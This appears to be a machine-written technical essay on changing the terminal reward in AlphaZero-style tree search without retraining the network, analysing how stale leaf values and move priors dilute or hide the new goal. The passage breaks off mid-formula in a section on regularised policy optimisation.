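# Changing the terminal reward in AlphaZero-style tree search

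## Where the goal enters an AlphaZero-style program

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. It reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play with only the rules of each game. It chooses moves using a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position and returns an estimate of the result and a probability for each legal move. The search uses those outputs to examine possible continuations. Several open-source Go and chess engines follow the same design.

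The search also needs a number for each finished game, called the terminal reward. The rules supply it, usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A programmer can change it in a few lines of code without changing the network, for example so that whoever gives checkmate scores −1. But the network learned from millions of games under the old scoring, so its estimates still reflect it. Whether the program then plays for the new goal, the old one or an inconsistent mix of the two depends on how the search combines the terminal reward with the network's estimates.

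### One simulation, step by step

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the search in most detail, for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only program from which AlphaZero grew. The search builds a tree with positions as nodes and moves as branches. It runs a fixed number of simulations per move, the search budget. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every position taking the move with the highest value of

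Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

The symbols mean the following:

- s is a position and a is a legal move in it.
- Q(s,a) is the average result of all earlier simulations that played a in s, from the viewpoint of the player to move in s.
- P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave to a before any search.
- N(s,a) counts the earlier simulations that played a in s, and N(s) is the sum of those counts over all legal moves in s.
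- c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration against the weight of results so far.

The second term is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the move gets more visits. The search therefore mostly follows the priors early on and the averages later.

In an invented position from a line-making game such as noughts and crosses, X is to move and has three legal moves. Nine simulations have already gone through these moves, so √N(s) = 3, and c is set to 1.

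| Move | Prior | Visits | Average result for X | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | +0.10 | 0.10 + 0.6 · 3/7 = 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | +0.20 | 0.20 + 0.3 · 3/3 = 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 + 0.1 · 3/2 = −0.15 |

*Selection* takes B. O then has two replies, D and E. One earlier simulation tried D (prior 0.7) and returned a value of −0.10 for O. No simulation has tried E (prior 0.3), and AlphaGo Zero starts an untried move at an average value of 0. D scores −0.10 + 0.7 · 1/2 = 0.25 and E scores 0 + 0.3 · 1/1 = 0.30, so the simulation plays E and reaches a position not yet in the tree.

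Suppose the game is not over at that position. *Expansion* adds the position to the tree. *Evaluation* runs the network on it once to get priors for X's next moves and a leaf value, which is the network's estimate of the game's final outcome. Say the leaf value is +0.5 for X. *Backup* then goes back up the path, adding one visit to each move and including the leaf value in its average. The sign is reversed at alternate levels because what is good for X is bad for O. Move B had two results adding up to +0.4, so with this third result its average is (0.4 + 0.5)/3 = +0.30.

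Suppose instead that E completes O's line. The game is over, so the search takes the score from the rules and doesn't use the network's value. X has lost, so the score is −1, B's average drops to (0.4 − 1)/3 = −0.20, and the next simulation goes to A. If the rule is inverted so that completing a line loses, the same simulation returns +1, B's average rises to (0.4 + 1)/3 = +0.47, and the next simulation goes through B again. The 0.4 came from the network and is the same under both rules. On that next visit to B, the search picks D for O because E now averages −1 from O's side, and the values beyond D again come from the old network.

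When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, it instead samples moves in proportion to their visits for at least part of each game, to add variety. The averages affect the choice only through the visit counts, so a new terminal reward changes the move played only if it redirects enough simulations. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, and AlphaZero used 800 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). In its chess match, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second for a minute per move, or close to five million positions each time.

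Implementations vary in ways that matter a little here. Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, give each untried move the leaf value of its parent position and a visit count of one, whereas AlphaGo Zero starts both at zero. If the terminal reward changed, their version would start untried moves from an old estimate. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replace the constant c with a term that grows with the number of visits, from about 1.29 at 800 simulations to about 5.2 at a million.

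Older tree searches had no learned part. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the general scheme, in which a finished position returns its true score and an unfinished one returns an estimate. The estimate may come from a hand-written formula, a neural network or random playouts, where the program finishes the game with more or less random moves and uses the result. When playouts run to the end, every simulation ends in a finished game, so a new terminal reward would affect every number in the tree. AlphaGo Zero dropped playouts and relied on the network's value alone. This made the search simpler, but it also means that the scoring rule does not produce most of the values the search averages.

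### What training puts into the network

The network starts with random weights. The program plays against itself, using the search for both sides, and the rules score the final position as z: −1, 0 or +1. For every position along the way it stores two things, the result z from the viewpoint of the player to move and the vector π, the share of the visits that each move received in the search. Training then adjusts the network's two outputs, the value v and the move probabilities p, so as to reduce

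(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls v toward the average result of games that passed through similar positions. The other term pulls p toward the visit shares. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, and the loop repeats. For chess, Silver, Hubert and colleagues ran it for 700,000 training steps and 44 million games.

The value output learns game results, and the policy output learns where the search put its visits. The policy output therefore also learns the old goal, though less directly, because the old scoring and the values learned from it guided the search. A measurement on AlphaGo Zero shows how much the priors absorb this way. Silver and colleagues had the network play without any search, always taking the move with the highest probability, and it reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, the program rated 5,185,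 a huge difference on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. But the priors alone are still a strong player of the old game, rated close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015.

After training, then, the old goal sits in three places:

- the terminal reward, which the programmer wrote down;
- the leaf values, which the network learned from results under that reward;
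- the priors, which the network learned from searches under that reward.

The goal also affects the search settings, though this effect is surely minor compared with its effect on the network. The AlphaGo Zero team tuned the settings automatically for strength in self-play, which means strength at the old goal, and AlphaZero reused them for all three games. There is therefore no reason to expect c to be ideal for a new goal.

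### Changing the first place and nothing else

The intervention changes the terminal reward during search but leaves the network unchanged. A simulation that stops at a finished position now backs up the new score, z′, instead of the old score, z. A simulation that stops at an unfinished position still backs up the network's value estimate, v. The weights, priors, selection rule and search budget stay the same, and the program still plays the most-visited move. The network is then stale, because it was trained for the old goal but is used in a search that scores finished positions by the new one.

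The search applies z′ to both players, with opposite signs, so it plans against an opponent who also pursues the new goal. In the inverted game, this opponent is trying to lose too. If the real opponent plays normal chess, the plan may depend on replies they won't make.

This change is easy to program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain that the search uses the rules to generate the positions that follow from each move, detect the end of the game and score it. The AlphaGo Zero team used two scoring systems, with Tromp-Taylor rules (a simple formal way of counting Go) in search and training and Chinese rules in tournament games. A clean test must account for two features of AlphaGo Zero. It resigns when its estimated value falls below a threshold, and because that estimate relies on old leaf values, a program trying to lose might resign just as its plan begins to work. It also keeps part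 of the tree from one move to the next, so anyone who changes the reward mid-game should discard the stored averages.

Several other changes look similar and answer different questions.

*Retraining.* The AlphaGo Zero paper presents the rules and scoring as things one would have to replace for the program to *learn* a different game. AlphaZero did this for each of its games. The later journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports separate training runs of about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, on thousands of specialised chips. Retraining brings the values and priors into line with the new score. It can show that the method can learn the new game, but not what the old network does under a new score.

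*Flipping the sign of the value output* changes the leaf values for an inverted game but does not make them correct, so it is not a substitute for retraining. The value v estimates the result when both sides try to win the ordinary game. Its negative, −v, is therefore the right estimate for a game that both sides play normally and then score in reverse, but in an inverted game both sides try to lose by the ordinary rules. For example, a chess player with an extra queen has a value near +1 in the ordinary game. If giving checkmate loses, that player's value is not −1, because the player can avoid giving checkmate whenever another legal move exists.

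A designer can train one network on many scoring rules, giving it the current rule as an input along with the position. Its policy and value outputs then both respond to a change of rule, and the new goal is the same as, or at least close to, one used in training.

Boeckx and Neyt tested something close to the reverse of the intervention. During search, their program added a bonus to each leaf value for features that human Othello players like, such as holding corners, but the training target was still the actual result of the game. In theory, this type of bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. On its own, it made learning slightly slower than in plain AlphaZero. It helped when combined with an extra network output that predicted the same features, but the benefit shrank as the number of simulations rose. Boeckx and Neyt suggest that deeper search finds good strategies without guidance,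 which fits the idea that leaf values matter less when the search is larger. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a short conference paper that covers one game and measures training speed rather than play under a new goal.

### Four kinds of new score

A network trained on the old terminal reward will probably work better with a new reward that almost always agrees with the old one than with one that contradicts it outright.

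| Kind of change | What a finished game is worth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | win −1, draw 0, loss +1 | noughts and crosses in which three in a row loses |
| Re-pricing one result | win +1, draw −1, loss −1, for one named player | chess in which White must win |
| Grading by margin | a number that grows with the size of the win | Go scored by points |
| New winning condition | +1 for an event that used to decide nothing | chess won by bringing the king to the centre |

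Inverting the terminal reward produces the misère version of a game, in which the legal moves and final positions are the same but the signs of the rewards are reversed. This is the harshest case for the old network because the positions that network values most are often the ones to avoid, though not always, as the extra queen shows.

Changing the value of a draw is less drastic, since a win is still a win. But the backup step assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss, so a draw cannot count as −1 for both. It has to be a loss for one named player and a win for the other. The old network's output also lacks information that the search now needs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, because Go as they scored it has no draws, while AlphaZero estimates the expected outcome. An expected outcome of 0 may mean a certain draw or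 equal chances of winning and losing. If draws now count as losses, the certain draw is worth −1 and the equal chances are still worth 0, but the network gives the same value v for both.

When games are graded by margin, the old network is still right about who is winning but provides little information about the margin, because it was trained only on ±1, which scores a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty. The selection rule adds an average result to an exploration term built from probabilities, and Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that this works because values in two-player games stay within a fixed range. Raw Go points would swamp the exploration term. A graded score therefore has to fit the old range, or the experimenter changes how the program searches as well as its goal.

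A new winning condition can also change where games end. If a king in the centre wins at once, some positions that used to occur mid-game now end it, and the search scores them from the rules as soon as it reaches them. The less the two games have in common, the less reliable the old network will be. In the king-to-centre game, a large material advantage presumably still helps, but a network trained on ordinary chess will give a tiny prior to moves that march the king up the board.

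### Why MuZero offers no such switch

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero searches without access to the rules. One learned function turns the current position into a list of numbers, and a second predicts how those numbers change after each move. The program consults the real game only at the top of the tree, to find the legal moves.

AlphaZero ends a simulation when it reaches a finished game and takes the score from the rules. MuZero always uses the network's prediction, even at finished games, and a simulation can continue past the end of the game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value. The result of a board game enters MuZero as a reward on the last move, which the network learns to predict. MuZero's search therefore has no rule-based score to edit. Changing the network's predictions is possible, but that is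 a different intervention, closer to flipping the sign of the value output. The difference is unrelated to playing strength, since MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

### The claim

Retargeting means making a system pursue a new goal without retraining its network. The claim to test is that a new terminal reward only partly retargets an AlphaZero-style program, and that the effect is weaker with less search.

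With no search, the program plays the move with the highest prior, so the terminal reward has no effect on the choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that with unlimited search, this family of methods converges in two-player games on the result of best play by both sides. The terminal reward defines what best play is. With a real search budget, between these extremes, the old leaf values dilute the new score, and the old priors delay the search of moves needed for the new goal.

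Play is not guaranteed to improve steadily between the two extremes. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a 2007 result by Coquelin and Munos that, in the worst case, the time to converge grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. Nguyen and Ramanujan also found that more simulations led to worse moves under a wide range of conditions in a family of artificial games. They studied UCT, an older selection rule without priors, and their formal proof needs an extremely large exploration constant, so the finding may not carry over to AlphaZero's search in real games. It is still a reason to measure the effect at several budgets instead of assuming that it always grows. A stale network would refute the claim if it played well under the new score with only a handful of simulations, or if its play under that score got no better however long it searched.

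## Theory: how old leaf values dilute the new score

### The mixture formula

After the reward changes, a move's average Q mixes new scores z′ from finished games with old leaf values v from unfinished positions. The backup rule that Nguyen and Ramanujan state gives every result equal weight, regardless of when it came in.

Suppose N simulations have gone through a move and T of them ended in finished games. The sum of their results then consists of T new scores and N − T old leaf values. Write z̄′ for the mean of the new scores, v̄ for the mean of the old leaf values, and f = T/N for the terminal share. Then

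Q = f · z̄′ + (1 − f) · v̄

with all values taken from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move. The new goal has weight f in the average and the old goal has weight 1 − f.

Suppose a player has two moves, A and B. The old network's leaf values average +0.8 after A and −0.6 after B. Under the new rule, finished games score −1 after A and +1 after B. If both moves have the same terminal share f, A averages 0.8 − 1.8f and B averages −0.6 + 1.6f.

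| Terminal share f | Average for A | Average for B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | −0.60 | A |
| 0.10 | +0.62 | −0.44 | A |
| 0.25 | +0.35 | −0.20 | A |
| 0.41 | +0.06 | +0.06 | level |
| 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.20 | B |
| 1 | −1.00 | +1.00 | B |

The preference switches from A to B when f rises above 1.4/3.4, or about 0.41. At f = 0.25, the average still favours A by a wide margin, even though every finished game in the tree favours B.

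In general, let g be the gap in old leaf values in favour of one move and h the gap in new scores in favour of the other. The switch happens when the terminal share f reaches g/(g + h). If the old network separated A and B by 0.2, a terminal share of 9% would be enough. The threshold rises as h shrinks. If the finished games through A were a mixture of wins and losses averaging −0.2, and those through B averaged +0.2, then with the old gap of 1.4 the switch would not happen until f reached 78%.

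These thresholds apply to the averages, but the program plays the move with the most visits, and visit counts lag behind the averages. Grill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that when the search discovers a promising new leaf, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect the discovery. In the example, new simulations therefore begin to shift from A to B at roughly 0.41. If the search reaches that point late in its budget, it can run out of simulations before B has more visits than A.

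### What the example simplifies

Two moves in the same position rarely have the same terminal share. If f(A) and f(B) are the shares for moves A and B, B has the higher average when 1.8·f(A) + 1.6·f(B) is greater than 1.4. The averages tie at −0.28 when the share is 60% for A and 20% for B. If no simulation through B reaches the end of a game, A's average falls below B's only when A's share exceeds about 78%.

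The terminal share also depends on whether the player who can end the game benefits from doing so, because the search chooses moves for both sides using averages that already contain new scores. Suppose the opponent can answer A with a move that ends and wins the game under the new rule. After one visit, that reply has an average of +1 for the opponent, the highest possible, so nearly all later simulations through A take it and f(A) climbs toward 1. If the reply instead ends the game in a loss for the opponent, its average is −1 for them. The search then mostly explores other replies, and f(A) stays low unless other lines finish too.

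This is a problem for inverted games. In misère noughts and crosses, the player who completes a line loses. Both sides in the tree correctly avoid completing lines when they can, so the simulations continue into unfinished positions and return old leaf values. King-to-centre chess works the other way, since a player who can finish the game has every reason to. In inverted chess, a program with a stale network should therefore decline to give checkmate when it sees one, but otherwise build up its position much as it did before.

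The formula also treats v̄ as always wrong, but the old estimates sometimes rank the moves correctly for the new goal too, especially after a small change such as a new value for draws. In those cases, dilution does little harm. If the network has an outcome head, the programmer can recalculate both the leaf values and the scores of finished games using the new reward, which changes both terms of the mixture.

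### What unlimited search guarantees

With enough simulations, the old leaf values lose all their weight. The network evaluates each unfinished position in the tree only once, and later simulations pass through it and go further. A finished position, by contrast, returns its score on every visit. Let M be the number of unfinished positions that can follow a move, counting a position separately for each order of moves that leads to it. The search can collect at most M old leaf values below that move, so

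f ≥ 1 − M/N

and in a finite game f tends to 1 as N grows. Noughts and crosses, counted this way from the empty board, has 294,778 unfinished positions. After ten million simulations, at least 97% of all the results in the tree would be new scores.

Even with a terminal share near 1, correct play requires the average to settle on the best replies, because a mean over good and bad replies is not the value of a position. AlphaZero's selection rule ensures this in the limit. While a move's visit count n stays fixed, its exploration term, c · P · √N/(1 + n), grows without bound as the position's visit count N increases, so the search keeps returning to every move whose prior is above zero. But a move that is worse than the best one by Δ gets only about c · P · √N/Δ visits, so its share of the N visits shrinks toward zero.

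The rest of the argument works backwards from the end of the game. In a position where every legal move finishes the game, the average for each move is exact. The average for the whole position approaches the score of the best move as the share of visits to worse moves falls to zero. The search then has correct values to compare one move earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier move, back to the current position. In the limit, each average equals the result of best play by both sides under the new score, and the most-visited move is correct for the new goal. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT, the older rule without priors, also finds the optimal move in the limit, as Nguyen and Ramanujan recount. For AlphaZero's rule, Grill and colleagues show that the weight of the prior falls roughly as 1/√N, so the decision depends increasingly on the search averages.

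The old network can therefore delay the right answer but cannot change it, provided that the game is finite, no prior is exactly zero and the computer can store the whole tree. This guarantee is useful for a game the size of noughts and crosses but has almost no practical value for chess, where M is so large that the bound 1 − M/N stays far below zero for any budget a computer could run. There are 4,865,609 possible sequences of five half-moves from the starting position, about as many as the positions AlphaZero searched in a minute in its chess match, and only 347 of them end in checkmate. AlphaZero follows a few lines much further than five half-moves, but even a selective search will reach few finished games from the opening. It will reach many near the end of a game, so the new goal should affect late play first and may hardly change the opening at all.

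At ordinary budgets, the averages also include simulations that explored poor replies, which matters most where only one reply is good. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to measure how common such positions are in chess. In about 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed which side the engine favoured. They also proved that more search can make play worse even with perfect leaf values, because the search can explore the tree too evenly and give good and bad moves similar averages. A stale network's errors add to this problem.

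### Error bounds for lookahead

A simpler search makes it easier to see how much wrong leaf values can affect the result. Suppose a program examines every line d moves deep and assigns a value to the position at the end of each line. It then works back by minimax, taking the largest value where the player moves and the smallest where the opponent moves. Let V′(s) be the correct value of a position s under the new score, and let ε be the largest error |v(s) − V′(s)| at any unfinished position.

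If several numbers are each wrong by at most ε, their maximum and minimum are also wrong by at most ε. Repeating this step up the tree shows that the computed value of each candidate move is wrong by at most ε. In the worst case, the program overrates a bad move by ε and underrates the best one by ε, so the move it picks can be worse than the best by up to 2ε.

In many planning problems outside board games, a discount factor α below 1 reduces the weight of distant results. An error d moves away counts α^d times as much, so the bound becomes 2α^d · ε. With α = 0.9 and a lookahead of 20 moves, it falls to about 0.24ε. Bertsekas (2024) states in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, discounting and a long enough lookahead make the resulting policy optimal however large the error in the starting values.

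AlphaZero plays chess without a discount, so a win counts the same in two moves or in eighty. This means α = 1 and the bound is 2ε at every depth. In an inverted game, ε can be as large as 2, because the old network may give +1 to a position whose correct value is now −1. The bound is then 4, which rules nothing out, because even the worst possible mistake, turning a win into a loss, lowers the score by only 2.

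Finished games reduce the error because a line that ends within the lookahead gets its exact score. If all lines end, the computed value is exact. AlphaZero's averages have a similar bound. If every old leaf value in a tree were replaced by the correct new value and the visits stayed the same, each of the (1 − f)N leaf results would change by at most ε, so the average would change by at most (1 − f) · ε. With ε = 2, a terminal share of 90% limits this error to 0.2. Searching deeper without reaching any finished games leaves the limit at 2.

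That is a worst case, and one might hope that a good network does better in practice. For this purpose a good network is little help. Let V(s) be the correct value under the *old* score. At every unfinished position it satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that a position is worth as much as its best move:

V(s) = the maximum, over legal moves, of −V(next position)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A new terminal reward changes the values of finished games but leaves this equation unchanged for all other positions. If a network has learned V perfectly, a minimax lookahead of any depth that reaches no finished game will return exactly V(s) and choose a move that is best for the old goal. More training on the old game therefore brings the program closer to perfect play for the old goal but does not help it find the new one.

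### Bertsekas's case for lookahead

Dimitri Bertsekas, a control theorist, is much more hopeful about using old values in a new problem. Bertsekas (2021), in *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control*, treats AlphaZero as a model for controlling machines and other systems. His central claim is that one step of lookahead from an approximate value function amounts to one step of Newton's method toward the solution of the Bellman equation. Newton's method replaces an equation's curve with a tangent line and solves for the line instead. When the first guess is close enough to the solution, each step greatly reduces the error. If the problem changes, the equation changes with it, and lookahead then takes a Newton step toward the new solution. Bertsekas (2022), in *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control*, calls this step the major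 determinant of the system's performance and gives offline training a secondary role.

His worked example is a system whose state is a single number x. The controller chooses an input u, the state becomes x + bu, and each step adds a cost of x² + ru². The aim is to bring x to zero at low total cost. For b = 2 and r = 0.5, the best policy is u = −0.449x. He then changes b or r, keeps this policy fixed and compares the total costs of the old policy, the best new policy and a lookahead policy. The lookahead policy tries each possible input for one step and assumes that the old policy takes over afterwards, with all costs calculated using the new values of b and r. Evaluating a choice by playing an existing policy forward is called rollout.

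Suppose r rises from 0.5 to 10, which makes the penalty on the input twenty times as large. Bertsekas's formulas give the following costs starting from x = 1. The second row is not in his comparison but uses the same formulas.

| Policy after r rises to 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Old policy, unchanged | 3.05 |
| One-step lookahead with the old value function | 2.37 |
| One-step lookahead with the old policy re-simulated at the new costs | 2.20 |
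| Best policy for the new costs | 2.16 |

The old policy's cost is 41% above the minimum. One step of lookahead with rollout cuts the excess to 2%, and even the stale value function does fairly well, at 10%.

One step of lookahead helps much more here than in the Bellman argument for chess because the new penalty r applies to every input, so it affects the first step. A terminal reward is zero until the game ends, so one-step lookahead from a perfect old value function changes the choice of move only where some legal move finishes the game. The lookahead does use the new Bellman equation, but at nearly every position that equation is the same as the old one. Each further move of lookahead lets the new score affect positions one move further from the end.

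Bertsekas's rollout result also doesn't depend on old values. He reuses the old *policy* and evaluates that policy again under the new conditions. The equivalent for a board game would be the full playouts that AlphaGo Zero dropped, with the old network choosing the moves and the new rule scoring the result. The average would contain no old leaf values, but it would still reflect the old goal, because both sides would be choosing moves to achieve it. In an inverted game, such playouts would estimate −v, which is not the misère value.

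Other conditions narrow the argument further. Bertsekas says that lookahead typically fails when the starting values lie outside the region from which Newton's method converges. His remedies are a more powerful network and a longer lookahead, but a more powerful network doesn't help if it has learned the wrong target, so only a longer lookahead remains. Most of his theory also concerns a single decision-maker. He notes that two-player zero-sum games are more complicated because the Bellman equation can lose the concavity that the convergence argument relies on. He adds that AlphaZero would be closer to his control setting if it faced a known opponent whose every move it could predict. The game would then be a one-player problem, and rollout under the new score would be guaranteed to do at least as well as the old policy.

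Finally, the first step of lookahead must be accurate. Bertsekas warns that pruning moves at this step, which he says Monte Carlo tree search often does, can seriously harm the result. He describes resilience to changed conditions as a benefit "not observed in the context of games", whose rules stay fixed, so applying it to a new terminal reward extends his argument. The extension is most plausible near the end of a game, or when the new score gives rewards during play. It gives little reason to expect a stale network to play the opening well when the goal in chess switches from winning to losing.

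### Proven wins and losses

Because the search averages the results of all simulations through a move, the move's value falls slowly even after the search finds a certain loss. Suppose the search has run 400 simulations through move A, with old leaf values averaging +0.8. It then finds an opponent's reply that wins at once under the new score. From then on, nearly every simulation through A returns −1. It takes 320 of these to bring A's average down to zero and 1,400 to bring it down to −0.6, the old leaf value of move B (leaving aside the exploration term). With a budget of 800 simulations per move, the program would play A and lose to a reply it had already found.

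In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver*, Winands, Björnsson and Saito (2008) designed a remedy for this kind of failure. Their method, MCTS-Solver, changes the backup and selection steps so that the search can mark positions as proven wins, proven losses or unresolved. A position is a proven win if at least one legal move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a proven loss if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. Proven results go up the tree along with the averages and override them. In the example, one finished game proves that the opponent wins after A, so the 400 old leaf values no longer affect its value.

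The designers tested the method in Lines of Action, a board game that a player wins by joining all their pieces into one connected group. According to Winands and Björnsson, plain averages do not approach the true value quickly enough in this game, because it can end suddenly and the winning line is often narrow. In Go, where games have a more or less fixed length, ordinary tree search finds the best endgame moves relatively fast. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver* reports that the program with the solver scored 65% against a version without it. Both versions played the ordinary game, so this result measures the value of proofs in general. The gain could well be larger with a stale network, because the averages that the proofs override would be further from the truth.

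The program should also use the proofs when it picks the move to play. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) recommends playing a proven win regardless of its visit count or average score. This removes the lag between averages and visits, at least where a proof exists. In that paper, "disproven" covers every result other than a win, so the label does not separate draws from losses. If the new goal changes the value of draws, the search would need to track each result separately. *Monte Carlo Game Solver* (2020) notes that researchers have extended the solver to games with more than two outcomes, and that the main drawback of solving a game outright this way is having to hold a large tree in memory.

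How much the solver helps depends on the new rule. Proving a win takes only one winning move, so in king-to-centre chess a single finished game can prove a position won. Inverted games are harder because the player who finishes the game usually loses, and proving a loss requires checking every legal move. If a player in inverted chess has thirty legal moves and one gives checkmate, the other twenty-nine avoid an immediate loss. The search learns to avoid the mating move, but it proves nothing about the position, whose value still comes from the old network. In noughts and crosses, the board fills up within nine moves, so proofs can spread back to the start.

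In either kind of game, the search has to try the decisive move once before it can prove anything, and the old prior largely determines how soon it tries that move.

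## Theory: how old move priors hide moves that the new goal needs

Until a simulation has gone through a move, the search has no result for it and ranks it by its prior and a default value. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, notes that the prior is especially important for these unexplored moves.

Suppose White's king is one step from the centre in king-to-centre chess, and the old network gives the winning step a prior of 0.1%. The search must try the move to discover that it wins, but with such a small prior it may never try it.

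### Simulations before a first visit

An untried move has no visits, so its selection score is q₀ + c · P · √N, where q₀ is the default value and N counts the simulations through the position so far. Suppose that one leading move, with average q, has taken nearly all of them. Its own exploration term is then close to zero and its score is about q. The untried move gets its first visit when c · P · √N exceeds the gap q − q₀, which means

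N > (gap / (c · P))²

Halving the prior therefore makes the wait four times as long.

The value of c has to match the scale of the results. *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), a post from the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, reports that DeepMind's pseudocode scores a loss as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. On that scale c starts at 1.25. With a gap of 0.5 and c = 1.25, a move with a prior of 1% is first tried after about 1,600 simulations, and a move with a prior of 0.1% after about 160,000. On a scale from −1 to +1, the gap and c both double, so N stays the same.

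In AlphaZero, as in MuZero, c also grows slowly with N. Charles University's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021) gives the formula as

c(N) = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

and remarks that DeepMind published no experiments in support of the two constants. The growth hardly matters for short waits but shortens long ones a lot.

| Prior of the untried move | First visit with c fixed at 1.25 | First visit with growing c |
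|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 | 64 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 1,430 |
| 0.1% | 160,000 | 43,000 |
| 0.01% | 16,000,000 | 945,000 |

These are slight underestimates, because the leading move keeps a small exploration term. If its prior is 80%, the 1,600 becomes about 1,750.

At AlphaZero's training budget of 800 simulations, the search would not try any move with a prior below about 1.4%. The winning king step, at 0.1%, would need more than fifty times that budget. In match play, at 80,000 positions a second, the search would first try the king step after about half a second, and after a full minute it would have tried every move with a prior above roughly 0.003%. But N counts the visits to a single position, and most positions deeper in the tree get only a tiny fraction of the total. A position that gets 800 visits during that minute has the same 1.4% cutoff as the root of a training search.

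### The default value of an untried move

The gap depends on the value the search assigns to moves it has not tried, known as first-play urgency. According to the 2018 Leela post, AlphaZero counts these moves as lost, so q₀ is 0 and the gap equals the value of the leading move. A gap of 0.5 then corresponds to an even game. If the old network rates the position as nearly won, at 0.9, a move with a prior of 0.1% is first tried after about 91,000 simulations instead of 43,000. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, an undated explainer, also puts the default at 0 but describes it as the value of a draw. The 2018 account seems more reliable because it is based on a reading of the pseudocode.

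Leela's search assigns an untried move the parent position's average value, minus a deduction that depends on the total prior of the moves already tried. The gap in value between tried and untried moves is then roughly the size of this deduction, whether the position looks good or bad. With a deduction of 0.2, a move with a 0.1% prior would get its first visit after about 13,000 simulations.

When the moves already tried look worse than the default value, the gap is negative and the search immediately tries new moves, however small their priors. In *What the FPU?* (2024), a developer describes something similar in a program for five in a row. Whenever the second player was to move, the tree contained hundreds of moves with very few visits, usually one, and the developer suspected that the default value was the cause. That would make sense if the second player was usually losing, because every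 tried move would soon fall below the default.

The same mechanism can help a stale network find new moves. Once the search reaches finished games in which the familiar moves lose under the new rule, the average values of those moves drop and the search tries others. Old leaf values delay this by keeping the averages high, as in the mixture formula. A search that reaches few finished games is therefore slow both to revalue familiar moves and to try neglected ones.

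Priors are sharper in some positions than in others. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), on chess networks that play without search, explains that AlphaZero's visit counts stay spread out where several moves are reasonable and concentrate in forced or clearly decided positions. Training passes this pattern on to the priors. A stale network learned the pattern under the old goal, so its priors should be narrowest where ordinary chess has one crushing move. In inverted chess, that may well be a move to avoid.

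### Moves that pay off later

One visit is enough for a move that ends the game. Any other move returns an old leaf value on its first visit and has to earn more visits before the search gets far beyond it. After n visits, the next one comes when

N > ((1 + n) · gap / (c · P))²

where the gap is now the difference between the leading move's average and this move's own average. With c fixed and the gap unchanged, the tenth visit takes a hundred times as many simulations as the first.

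Suppose White's king needs two steps to reach the centre, each with a prior of 1%. To try the second step even once, the search must visit the position before it about 1,430 times. All those visits must pass through the first step, which is a bad move by the old values. If the first step's average value stays 0.1 below the leading move's, it gets 1,430 visits after about 4.6 million simulations, or about a minute of AlphaZero's match search. If it stays 0.5 below, it needs about 60 million simulations. Both estimates ignore Black's reply between the two steps, which splits the visits further. A plan of several quiet moves is therefore much harder to find than a single odd move, and lines that make sense only under a new goal will often consist of quiet moves.

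### The opponent's moves

The search uses the same rule to choose the opponent's replies, so it first tries replies that suited the old goal. In king-to-centre chess, suppose White considers a move that lets Black's king step into the centre and win, and the network gives that step a prior of 1%. In a search of 800 simulations, White's move might receive 600. In an even game, the search tries Black's winning step only after about 1,430 visits to that position, so it misses the win. The average value of White's move stays high, and White plays it and loses on the next turn.

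If the program overlooks one of its own winning moves, it may get another chance a move later, but overlooking an opponent's reply can lose the game immediately. The search also favours moves whose refutations it has not explored, because those moves keep the highest average values.

The old priors may occasionally help if the real opponent is playing ordinary chess, because they pull the opponent's simulated replies back toward ordinary moves. The search may then predict this opponent better than a correct search of the new game would. If so, the program would do better in the actual game, but for reasons that have little to do with retargeting.

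### Search as regularised policy optimisation

So far the prior has controlled when the search tries a move. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* describes its influence on the whole distribution of visits. Grill and colleagues proved that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the probabilities y(a) that maximise

Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

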